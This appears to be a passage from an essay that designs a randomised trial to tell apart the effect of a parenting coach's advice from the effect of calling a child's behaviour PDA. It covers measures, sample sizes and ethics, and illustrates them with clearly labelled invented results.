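### A trial that separates the advice from the label

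The researchers could randomly assign families to four versions of the coach. Two would recommend indirect requests and fewer demands, and two would recommend clear instructions and praise, as in standard parent training. Within each pair, one version would call the child's behaviour PDA and mention the disagreement, and the other would describe the same behaviour without naming it. Everything else, including the tone and length of the messages, would stay the same.

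Evaluators could compare the versions by how often the child gets ready for school without serious distress. Counting refusals would be a poor measure, because a parent who makes fewer demands will get fewer refusals even if the child copes no better. Parents know what advice they have followed, so independent raters should score short recordings of school mornings. The raters might guess the advice from how a parent talks, but they would rarely know whether the parent had seen the label.

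Here are some invented results, showing the average number of mornings out of ten on which children got ready without serious distress:

| Advice | Behaviour described without a label | Behaviour called PDA |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions and praise | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Indirect requests and fewer demands | 5.0 | 5.5 |

If the company had compared only its full product with standard advice, it would have found a gain of 1.5 mornings and probably credited its understanding of PDA. Comparing all four versions shows that the advice added 1.0 mornings and the label added 0.5. The label might have helped by making parents more patient, which would be a real benefit but wouldn't show that PDA is a distinct condition.

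To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations from either the advice or the label, the researchers would need results from about 350 families. To allow for a fifth dropping out, they should recruit about 440, or 110 for each version. Another 110 families could wait six months for the coach, since comparing the four versions with each other can't show whether any of them is better than no coach.

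Parents who have used the term PDA for years won't forget it just because an app leaves it out, so the researchers should recruit mainly through schools, family doctors and ADHD clinics, and separately analyse the parents who already use the term. It would also be unethical to tell randomly chosen parents that their child definitely has PDA, so the trial would measure the effect of a cautious label and might underestimate the effect of a confident one.

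The same trial could begin to test whether the category helps in choosing advice. Before it starts, parents would fill in an existing demand avoidance questionnaire, and neither they nor the coach would see the score. If the category helps, children with high scores should do better with indirect requests, and children with low scores should do better with clear instructions. Researchers looked for this kind of crossover with learning styles and mostly failed to find it. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups' responses would take about 1,400 families, even if the groups were equal in size, so a trial of 440 families could detect only a very large difference.

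The researchers should contact the families again after a year to find out what parents now expect of their child, whether anyone has told the child about the label, and whether the label appears in a school or medical record. If the advice helped and the label didn't, the charity could pay for a version without the label. If the label helped too, the charity should keep it only if the parents who were given it expected no less of their children than the other parents did. If no version did better than the waiting list, the charity should keep the rest of its £300,000.
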